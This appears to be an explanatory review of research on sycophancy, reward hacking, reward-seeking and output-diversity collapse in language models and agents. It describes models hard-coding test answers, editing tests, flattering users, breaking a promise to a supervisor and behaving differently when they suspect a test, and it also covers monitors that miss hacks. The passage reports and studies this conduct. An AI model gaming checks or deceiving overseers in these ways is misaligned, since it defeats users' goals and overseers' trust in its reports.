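Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provide the classic evidence for the reward account in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. In existing preference data, answers that matched a user's views were more likely to be preferred. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a persuasive sycophantic answer over a correct one, and optimizing against the preference models sometimes made answers less truthful.

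The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of sycophancy outside the lab. Lambert's *Lecture 9* summarizes OpenAI's account. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which outweighed the main rewards during reinforcement learning. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a report from DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI said the new signal had weakened other rewards that had limited sycophancy.

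Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but offline tests looked good and users in a trial preferred the new version. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The user trial could not replace one, because it measured the same approval that the model had learned to get.

The sudden increase in sycophancy between two updates of ChatGPT's GPT-4o is strong evidence that a reward can make sycophancy much worse. The software developer Simon Willison noted that GPT-4o had gone through five major updates by then. OpenAI makes such updates by post-training a pretrained model, so ordinary imitation during pretraining cannot easily explain the change. But the case does not show how sycophantic the earlier versions were, or where their sycophancy came from.

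Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be greater when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, because people tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs. An independent rater is less likely to share the prompt writer's belief that Perth is the capital. This may help explain why thumbs-up ratings were so harmful, since the users who give them are always judging replies to their own messages.

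### Does optimization create sycophancy or enlarge it?

The exact solution from earlier gives a fairly precise answer for an idealized case. Suppose a user states a false belief and the reference model agrees with probability p. Shapira and colleagues compare the average of exp(r/β) among agreeing answers, m₁, with the same average among correcting answers, m₀. (They write β for the inverse of the penalty strength used here.) After optimization, the odds of agreement are

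$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

Optimization increases sycophancy if m₁ is larger than m₀ and reduces it if m₁ is smaller. Suppose the reference model agrees 10% of the time and every agreeing answer scores 0.2 points more than every correcting one. The optimum then agrees 12% of the time at β = 1, 45% at β = 0.1 and nearly always at β = 0.01. If the correcting answers score 0.2 points more instead, agreement falls to 1.5% at β = 0.1.

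Strictly, optimization can only amplify a behaviour that the reference model already has, but in practice this can look the same as creating a new one. A reference model that agrees once in 100,000 attempts would seem free of sycophancy in any ordinary test, but with the same 0.2-point lead for agreement, the optimum at β = 0.01 agrees more than 99.9% of the time.

A reward model can also score correction higher on average and still produce sycophancy, so checking its average scores would not reveal the risk. Suppose correcting answers all score 0, while 99% of agreeing answers score −0.1 and the remaining 1%, which are unusually persuasive, score 1. At β = 1, optimization slightly reduces agreement. At β = 0.1, the few persuasive answers outweigh the rest, and the odds of agreement rise by a factor of about 220.

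Shapira and colleagues used real reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts that stated a false belief. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts. The models that wrote the scored answers were told to agree or correct, so the share of prompts might differ for answers written without such instructions. Still, the reward models favoured correction on most prompts, which helps explain why preference training sometimes lowers sycophancy.

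They also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop optimization from increasing agreement, which is a penalty of β log(m₁/m₀) on agreeing answers, or 0.2 points in the simple example. To apply this penalty, a developer would need a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

Preference training can increase sycophancy even if nobody prefers agreement. In Olmo 3's preference data, the winning answers agreed with users slightly less often than the losing ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it won 10.6% of the time. But for half of the pairs, the developers took the winning answers from a large Qwen model and the losing ones from a small one, and the large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive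 Preference Optimization* shows that the model trained on these pairs learned this difference between the two Qwen models from answers that contained no visible trace of it.

DPO on answer pairs from a large and a small Qwen model gave a sycophancy rate of 35% when the large model's answers were the winners and 0.6% when the small model's were. The rate before DPO was 12%. Retraining Tulu 3 on pairs from the same two models more than doubled its rate, although its original preference training had lowered it. Supervised training on Olmo 3's winning answers produced less than half of DPO's increase, so most of the effect came from the contrast between winners and losers. The increase came neither from imitating agreeable people nor from a reward for agreement, and searching the data for flattery would not have prevented it.

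Imitation better explains why models follow claims in their prompts, since base models do the same without ever having been trained with a reward. Models mostly need post-training before they give in to an objection that offers no reasons, but supervised examples are often enough, and preference training can then greatly raise or lower the rate. The case for learned approval-seeking is strongest for the GPT-4o update, where OpenAI itself blamed user ratings. The evidence comparing training stages comes from open models, mostly with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Commercial developers train much larger models on private ratings from their own users, so approval may matter more in the chatbots that most people use.

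## Reward hacking in agents trained by reinforcement learning

An agent whose reward comes from a program cannot earn it by flattering a human rater, but it may still find a way to earn it without doing the task. It can also access things a chatbot cannot, and Wang and colleagues include tests, logs and tools among the parts of a scoring system that an agent may be able to alter. But agents also fail because they make mistakes, misread the task or lack the skill, and those failures can receive the same scores as reward hacking.

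### One task, five outcomes

Suppose a developer asks an agent for a function that counts the working days between any two dates in England, excluding weekends and public holidays. A program runs four tests, each with two dates and an expected count. The reward is 1 if all four pass and 0 otherwise. The table lists five things the agent might do. The last column gives invented figures for how often the function would be right on dates outside the tests.

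| What the agent does | Reward | Right on new dates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the task | 1 | 100 |
| Honest error: forgets that a holiday falling on a weekend moves to a weekday | 1 | 90 |
| Lack of skill: cannot work out the date of Easter, leaves those holidays out and reports that a test fails | 0 | 75 |
| Misunderstanding: believes Easter Monday is a working day and "corrects" the test | 1 | 75 |
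| Reward hack: stores the four expected counts and returns an error for all other dates | 1 | 0 |

The developer asked for a function that works on any dates, but the scoring program tested it on only four pairs. Four of the five outcomes earn full reward, so training reinforces them equally. The agent that reported its failure earns nothing, although its function is right on new dates as often as that of the agent that changed the test. Wang and colleagues trace reward hacking partly to this kind of compression, in which a check gives very different behaviours the same score.

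The developer can start to tell the outcomes apart by trying new dates, which immediately expose stored answers. If the agent misunderstood the task, telling it that Easter Monday is a holiday and that the tests are correct should fix the problem, but an agent that was only trying to pass the tests might look for another shortcut. Lack of skill is harder to separate from hacking because an agent may store the answers only after several honest attempts have failed. If it solves easier versions properly, lack of skill explains the shortcut, but the result is still a hack.

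Asking the agent is less reliable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models described their own attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often said it was allowed, and AISI thinks they may have genuinely misunderstood. OpenAI's o3, an older model, seems to have understood better. In 2025, the independent evaluator METR asked it ten times whether a hack of this sort matched the user's intentions, and it answered no every time.

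### How often agents cheat

METR published some of the first systematic rates of reward hacking in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on a large set of software tasks and in 30.4% of runs on a smaller set of AI research tasks. METR thought the rate was probably higher on the research tasks because o3 could see the whole scoring function. o3 is now an old model, but these figures show how much the rate can depend on the choice of tasks.

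Current models differ even more. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 with results from 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, about 78 times Astra's rate.

AISI tested slightly older models and found a much narrower range of cheating rates. The models had to find hidden text by breaking into a computer system. AISI counted an action as cheating if it was outside the task's scope or against its rules and the model used it as a shortcut. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the rates were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus, with 475 runs per model. The differences among the three OpenAI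 models could easily be due to chance.

The ranking of models also depends on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol was unremarkable in AISI's comparison, but METR recorded a higher cheating rate for it than for any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. With only 25 scenarios, an average may depend on the choice of scenarios as much as on the model. A model that always cheated in 16 of them and never in the other nine would score 64%, close to Gemini 3.8 Flash's figure, but its users might see almost no cheating or a lot, depending on their work.

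### What the spread implies about inevitability

Wang and colleagues call reward hacking the inevitable consequence of optimizing against a compressed version of what people want. Gray Swan's results are strong evidence against this claim if it means that capable agents must hack often. The best-ranked models include some of the most capable ones available, and two models from the same company differ by a factor of about eight. CyberScoop reports that AISI also found newer or more advanced models were no more likely to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes the institute's explanation that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially shape the behaviour.

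The weaker claim that some hacking will remain wherever the score is imperfect still holds, since none of the five rates is zero. If each run has an independent 0.8% chance of a hack, an agent given 100 such tasks has a 55% chance of hacking at least once. A low rate may also understate the problem if a model behaves better when it recognizes a test. GPT-5.5, for example, has treated an apparent conflict between a grader's wishes and a user's as a test and sided with the user for that reason.

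Developers can use a monitor to flag hacks during training and subtract reward for them, but monitors miss some hacks, and the penalty can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor does not catch. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) tests a different method, in which a flagged attempt updates only a separate set of parameters that the developer deletes after training. In small models with simple monitors, this prevented hacks, including some the monitors could not detect, and the models still learned the intended task. It is too early to know whether the method works at the scale of a commercial agent, but the result suggests that a model can learn a task from an imperfect score without also learning the hack.

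### Hacks in a grid world

The commercial models in these comparisons were trained privately, so outsiders can't tell which training step led them to cheat. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) used a simpler setup. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid-based games from 2017, into text games that a language model could play. In some of these games, the observed reward leaves out part of what the designer wanted, and a hidden score records the rest. The prompt showed the model the grid and the available moves without explaining the goal.

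Çağatan and Zhao first tested four models with no training on the games. In one game, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but it can also raise its observed reward by making them only look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on observed reward and 3.41 on the hidden score, which is consistent with that exploit. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that hacking emerges without task-specific training.

Some other examples look more like misunderstanding than reward hacking. In the Absent Supervisor game, the agent can take a shortcut across a hazard, but it loses reward for doing so if a supervisor is present. All four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. A model exploiting the supervisor's absence would have taken the longer route when watched, so these models had probably not worked out that the shortcut was forbidden.

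The Boat Race game rewards an agent for stepping onto arrow tiles, and the designer wants it to complete laps of a track. GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one arrow and earned an average observed reward of 9.43, while a Qwen reasoning model that completed laps earned 24.07. Incompetence explains GPT-5-mini's apparent exploit at least as well as reward hacking does, because it earned less reward than the intended behaviour.

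Good behaviour can also come from misunderstanding. In a game that tests whether an agent resists being switched off, the same Qwen model got close to the best possible hidden score. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the off-switch tile for an object to collect. It walked onto the tile, was shut down, and concluded that the object "must have been picked up".

Çağatan and Zhao tested the objection that a model can't be blamed for missing a goal it was never given. When they told a non-reasoning Qwen model to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. The reasoning model scored 48.42 without that instruction. A large part of the non-reasoning model's failure therefore came from the missing goal, and much of the rest probably came from lack of skill.

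The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the games. Observed reward rose, but the hidden score failed to improve and sometimes fell. Larger models, prompts that encouraged exploration, a bonus for randomness and finer assignment of credit to individual moves did not fix this. The lack of improvement is unsurprising, since the reward did not include the hidden score. According to the paper, the models could already play well enough to find a rewarding strategy early, and they settled on it before they had tried the safer ones. More skill at the start could therefore lead a model to settle on a bad strategy sooner.

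### Does the agent care what the grader wants?

Reward hacking is a kind of behaviour, and reward-seeking is one possible reason for it. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) defines a reward-seeking model as one that actively reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. An agent may hack without seeking reward if it hard-codes test answers out of habit, with no notion of a grader. Another agent may consider hard-coding the answers, decide that a grader would notice, and write a proper function instead. This agent is seeking reward without hacking, and its code is indistinguishable from that of an agent that wanted to help.

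*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for such a motive by changing what models believe about their graders. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety research organization Apollo Research, began with harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to build a Python list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. They described a fictional world in which OpenAI's automatic grader rewards comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership prefers loops. A language model expanded the description into thousands of invented articles, memos and papers, and the researchers trained one copy of the model under study on them. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then did the same coding tasks.

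Let R be the share of programs that use comprehensions. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader likes comprehensions, leadership likes loops}) - R(\text{the reverse})$$

The gap is 1 for a model that always follows the grader, −1 for one that always follows the leadership, and about zero for one that ignores both. The second party is necessary because models attribute one party's preferences to another. In a preliminary experiment with one party at a time, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and used comprehensions.

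Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four successive checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of o3, before any safety training. They tested three choices of style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law that served as a control. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the other parties widened during training. The gaps among the other three parties changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to everything they read. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises, but smaller and mixed on two other main evaluations.

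The promise task also tested whether the agent would keep a promise to a supervisor not to use a certain tool when it later could not finish its work without that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, and the other set swapped the two preferences. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

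The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it had read any of the documents, so learning that the grader wanted completion did not make the model more dishonest than usual. The large change came from learning that the grader wanted honesty. A natural interpretation is that the model already assumed that graders reward finishing the task, though the experiment does not prove this.

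There is reasonable evidence that the method measures what it should. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' summary of the work, describes tests on two models that Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained to hack. In the model based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average gap from 33 to 86 percentage points. In the one based on Kimi K2.5, which Redwood had also judged to have learned hacking less thoroughly, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. The method did less well with a model that the researchers had trained to please users. On three of four evaluations, the model still leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because gpt-oss-120b had leaned that way before this training.

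The design also separates reward-seeking from imitation. The invented documents described what each party rewards but not how any AI model behaves, so they contained no behaviour to copy. Both copies had learned the same habits from the same human text, so the subtraction removes the effect of those habits. Few people have feelings about loops and comprehensions strong enough to explain a preference for whatever the grader likes. Since all four checkpoints came from the same run, a difference in pretraining text cannot explain why the later ones followed the grader's preferences more closely.

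The effect may not appear in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it by comparing versions of Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR, and did not find it. This might be because Olmo's developers used far less reinforcement learning than a commercial laboratory probably would. The effect might also depend on the particular tasks and graders in o3's training, which OpenAI has not published.

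### Which traits spread

If later checkpoints of o3 give more weight to the grader, something in training must have favoured that trait. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) proposes a general framework for finding the cause. The framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It is meant to replace theoretical arguments about which traits training favours with measurements.

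A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), borrows its mathematics from biology. In 1970, George Price published an equation for how the frequency of a gene changes under natural selection. Applied to an idealized model that shifts probability towards better-rewarded attempts in small steps of size η, the selection part of the equation becomes

$$\Delta p = \eta\, p\,(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}\big)$$

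where p is the share of attempts that show the trait, and the two averages are the rewards of attempts with and without it. Suppose 10% of attempts include reasoning about the grader, and they earn 0.7 on average while the rest earn 0.5. With η at 1, the trait's share rises by 1.8 percentage points in one step. If only 1% of attempts had the trait, the rise would be 0.2 points. If none had it, the trait could not spread at all.

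The equation depends only on which attempts earned more reward, not why. A trait can therefore spread because it tends to accompany something useful, an effect the paper calls hitchhiking. If longer reasoning earns more reward and also mentions graders more often, mentions of graders will become more common even if they contribute nothing. This is one reason to prefer Højmark and colleagues' experiment to a count of how often a model's reasoning mentions its grader.

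Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that more varied training, with the amount of computation held fixed, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose 10,000 training attempts are spread evenly across environments, and a shortcut works in only one of them. Training can reinforce the shortcut in 1,000 attempts if there are 10 environments, but in only 10 attempts if there are 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards could help in all 10,000 attempts, however many environments there are. *Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion with a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking was before training, the more diverse the training had to be for it to prevail. Each tenfold drop in the starting rate multiplied the required diversity by a roughly constant factor.

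Solving the problem properly also works across environments, so training on varied environments should encourage that too. Reward-seeking has an advantage over it only where a grader rewards something other than good work. Variety could make reward-seeking more common and still reduce visible hacking, because shortcuts that work in only a few environments would be reinforced less often. A developer who tracked only the rate of hacking would then conclude that the problem was shrinking.

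### Copying people who cut corners

Human programmers under pressure also game tests, by switching off failing ones or writing code that handles only the case their manager will check. Some of that code ends up in pretraining text. An agent that does the same may be reproducing a human pattern from that text, which would make its hack a typical-output failure.

Anthropic's *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025) provides evidence that text can change how often models hack. The researchers wrote one set of documents in which Anthropic's model Claude often hacks its rewards and another in which it never does. Neither set included examples of a hack. Models trained on the first set became more sycophantic and sometimes tried to overwrite the code that tested them. Models trained on the second set hacked about as much as before or less. Later training similar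 to that of a commercial model removed the most serious behaviour. Højmark and colleagues kept descriptions of how a model behaves out of their documents, but these documents included them, so the result is good evidence that models can pick up hacking by imitation. We can infer little from it about how much of the hacking in commercial agents started that way.

The gridworld study can't settle this either. GPT-5-mini had no practice at the games, but models of its kind typically go through reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Çağatan and Zhao began their own training from instruction-tuned models because small base models often made invalid moves. A fairer test would be to count how often a capable base model hacks coding tasks, then count again after reinforcement learning with a reward the model can't earn through shortcuts.

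Imitation does not easily explain some of the o3 results. If o3 were only copying careless programmers, it should have been about equally careless whatever it believed about the grader, and the rate at which it broke promises would not have ranged from 9% to 87%. A model could instead have learned from stories and research papers that AI systems pursue reward, and be acting out that role. But the early checkpoint was trained on the same stories and papers, so reinforcement learning must at least have strengthened the tendency to act it out.

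Imitation and reward more likely act in sequence, with models learning their first few hacks from human text and training then making those hacks more frequent. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which a model's state before reinforcement learning influences what the training reinforces. The Price equation gives an idea of how large this effect could be. Suppose one model hacks in 1% of attempts before training and another in 0.01%, and hacking earns both the same constant advantage. When the first model hacks half the time, the second will hack only about 1% of the time. Gray Swan found roughly this difference between Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.2 Astra, though nobody has shown that it arose this way.

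In this idealized case, the second model also reaches 50% if training lasts twice as long. Removing accounts of cheating from the pretraining text would therefore delay hacking, and would prevent it only if the starting rate became so low that no training attempt included a hack.

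## Comparing base models, instruction-tuned models and agents

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 lost the most diversity during supervised fine-tuning, where a model only imitates. This result goes against a popular account of these failures, in which imitation makes a model average and reward training then makes it narrow. If that account were right, the model should have kept its variety until training began to use rewards.

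### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of the model: the base model and 12 others from three lines of training. The Think line learned to reason from about 2.3 million worked answers by the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then went through DPO and RLVR. The Instruct line started from Think's fine-tuned version and trained on about 2.2 million examples from more sources, including several GPT models, before its own DPO and RLVR. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mix.

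Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 sets of tasks, which ranged from school mathematics and programming to stories and contested questions. The main measure was semantic diversity, the average distance between the embeddings of answers to the same prompt. The table shows how much each stage raised or lowered diversity, as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over the 15 sets.

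| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Think lost most of its variety by imitating two teachers, whose answers cover a much smaller range than the web does.

Diversity rose during Instruct's fine-tuning, from 38% of the base model's level, the same as Think's, to 62%, which gives the figure of −38. The first round of supervised fine-tuning therefore removed most of the diversity, and a second round, on answers from more sources, restored a good part of it. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the mix of data matters more than the method. That is plausible, but the second round also dropped the reasoning traces and added new kinds of task, so the number of sources may not be the whole explanation.

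DPO removed about a tenth of Think's remaining diversity and more than a third of Instruct's. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO has little to learn from after a collapse because the preferred and rejected answers are nearly alike. The small loss in the Think line may therefore reflect how much diversity earlier stages had already removed, so it is poor evidence that DPO is harmless.

Reinforcement learning slightly increased Think's diversity and slightly reduced Instruct's. But on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, this stage alone reduced Instruct's diversity by 37% of the base model's level.

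The RL-Zero result is limited evidence that rewards need not narrow a model, because most of these models learned rather little. Their accuracy on GSM8K was 50% to 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think, and a model that has hardly changed will naturally keep its variety. A version trained for longer on code is more informative, because it solved 67% of the HumanEval programming problems on the first attempt, more than three times the base model's rate. Its answers were slightly more diverse overall than the base model's (0.439 against 0.411), though its correct programs were somewhat less diverse (0.124 against 0.168, using embeddings designed for code). So a model can learn a good deal from rewards with only a modest loss of variety, at least on one task.

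A model trained by imitation learns the range of outputs in the text it imitates, which can be wide or narrow. Reward training can narrow that range, but how much depends on the reward and on the model before training. The RL-Zero models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, while those rewarded for code kept 88%.

Rewards may still have caused Think's loss. Both of its teachers had been trained with reinforcement learning, so Think may have copied a narrowness that rewards had produced in them. Yang and colleagues' stage comparison for sycophancy has the same weakness. Fine-tuning the base model on an equally large set of human-written answers would help settle whether rewards are responsible, because those answers would not be shaped by a reward model.

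The study covers one small model family, and every model was sampled at a temperature of 0.6. The developers recommend 1.0 for the base model, whose measured diversity was about 11% lower at 0.6. The table therefore understates the losses in diversity, but the effect is small compared with a loss of 62%.

Embeddings also miss some kinds of variety. On story prompts, Think's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

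Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first, to see whether the reasoning was suppressing variety. On GSM8K, diversity did not change and accuracy fell from 93% to 75%. They conclude that the collapse is in the weights and that removing the reasoning never restores diversity. But in their own results for summaries of Reddit posts, diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got much worse, so a lot of the recovered variety may consist of mistakes.

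### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas

When a model stops making mistakes, its answers become less varied, because wrong answers tend to differ from right ones and from each other. This loss of variety isn't a concern, so Karouzos and colleagues separated it from other losses by measuring diversity both among all answers and among correct answers only.

On GSM8K, diversity among all answers fell by 0.121, from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model. Diversity among correct answers fell by 0.085, from 0.135 to 0.050. About 70% of the lost diversity was therefore narrowing among correct answers, and the rest came from removing errors.

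The split varies a lot between tasks. Karouzos and colleagues estimate that narrowing among right answers accounts for 83% of the loss on IFEval (which tests whether answers obey formatting instructions), 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on MBPP (a set of simple programming problems), and less than 10% on HumanEval. These shares are rough. Applying the GSM8K calculation to the published averages for MBPP gives about 65% for Think instead of 38%. The comparison also includes only problems with at least two correct answers, which for a weak model are probably the easier ones.

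The lost variety had made voting useful. When the base model answered each GSM8K problem 16 times, taking the most common answer raised its accuracy from 56% to 80%. Voting raised Think's accuracy only from 93.0% to 93.4%, because its 16 answers were nearly identical. Most users would still prefer Think, which was more accurate with one attempt than the base model was with 16. On TruthfulQA, voting made every model less accurate, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

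Stories and contested questions have no correct answers to filter by, so this method doesn't work for them, though they are probably where the loss of diversity matters most. Think lost 63% of its diversity on stories and 78% on PRISM, a set of conversations that includes questions about values. A judge model still rated Think's individual stories above the base model's in 97% of comparisons.

### Does reinforcement learning shrink what a model can solve?

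Embedding distances say little about whether a model has lost the ability to solve anything. Researchers measure that with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and that training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But in 256 attempts the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model never solves B, so average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

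In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) did better than their base models on one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were given more attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics set, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts. The base models also gave high probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it already had, but doesn't teach it new ones.

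They also found that imitating a stronger reasoning model raised pass@k at every k they tested. Together with the Olmo results, this shows that diversity can fall while coverage rises. Think's answers to geometry problems were far more alike than the base model's, but it solved 60% of the problems within 16 attempts, compared with 50% for the base model.

A KL penalty did not preserve coverage either. With β at 0.001, single-attempt accuracy stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower than with no penalty. A β that small should have little effect, and the exact solution does not explain why it would make coverage worse.

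One reply is that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and on that measure reinforcement learning helps at every k. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems. For 24 of the 25 problems it had solved, at least one solution used valid reasoning. It is also very hard to pass a set of programming tests by luck. Guessing may well inflate some mathematics scores, but it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

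Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, agree that coverage falls but dispute what this means. They followed individual problems through training and found that the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved. A model can therefore learn to solve new problems even when its coverage falls overall. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

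Their explanation starts from the small number of samples used in training, where the model makes only eight attempts at each problem. If even one succeeds, the success rate is probably near one in eight, and at that rate pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. Further training on that problem cannot improve coverage, but it still sharpens the model. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the data, success on the training problems kept rising, but average accuracy on two hard test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, and pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The extra training was over-optimization in the plain sense if the goal is coverage, and mostly wasted if the goal is one right answer.

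Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. This is better evidence than tracking individual problems, because the experiment changes the suspected cause. Even when every attempt at a problem is wrong, training can make those attempts less likely, which leaves more probability for other answers, including correct ones. The result therefore also qualifies the argument in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) that standard training has nothing to reinforce on such problems.

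Other researchers disagree about where the limit lies. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) concludes that the current recipe mainly preserves a base model's coverage. Liu and colleagues, as summarized in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), argue that prolonged training expands it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes treating easy and borderline problems differently, because sharpening helps on easy problems while borderline ones need variety. These positions are more compatible than they sound, since they concern different lengths of training and different problems. Most of the direct evidence comes from models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so it doesn't establish a ceiling on what much larger training runs can teach.

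### Agents may gain coverage

An agent can use the result of one action to choose the next, which no number of independent guesses can replace. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, it must first look up the director and then search for that name. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave 100 questions of this kind to three versions of a model, with 64 attempts per question and up to five searches per attempt. The starting model solved 77, a version trained with reinforcement learning solved 81, and a version trained to imitate expert searches on the same training problems solved 73.

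Zhai and colleagues' counts are too small to show that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do, though they present the result as the first demonstration of this. After training, the agent solved five questions it had previously failed and failed one it had previously solved. A split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time if the training had no effect. They have stronger evidence that imitation did worse than reinforcement learning. The agent trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the agent trained by imitation could not, and missed only one that it could. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the study doesn't show how either agent compares with a true base model.

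In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) report a clearer advantage for trained agents, which stayed ahead of their starting models on four sets of tasks as the number of attempts grew. The advantage shrank when the agents had only a few turns, and on some tasks it reversed.

To find out why, the researchers put both models in the same situations partway through a task. The trained agent chose the better next action in only 47% of situations in a programming task and 43% in a grid game. When the previous step contained a planted mistake, it did so in 67% and 66%. The training had mainly taught the agent to recover from errors. In the programming task, the reward for the final result rose by 0.331 over training, while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097.

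That trade-off is acceptable when the agent can rerun its tests but dangerous when it is deleting database records. Zhu and colleagues call the trade-off a deployment risk. The reward did not depend on the individual steps, so the trade-off counts as an over-optimization failure only if the developer cared about them.

### Failures of neither kind

Some bad outputs come neither from favouring the common nor from chasing a score. A model may simply do different things on different days. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this by giving a model the same task at least 30 times and splitting its error into two parts:

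$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance is how much its attempts differ from that average. The share of the error that comes from variance is called error-incoherence. For programming agents, the researchers score each test as passed or failed. If an agent passes a test with probability q, its error on that test is

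$$1 - q = (1-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

and dividing the second term by the total gives an incoherence of q. An agent that passes 80% of the time therefore has an incoherence of 80%, and one that passes 20% of the time has 20%. High incoherence can belong to the better agent, because it describes the errors that remain and not how many there are.

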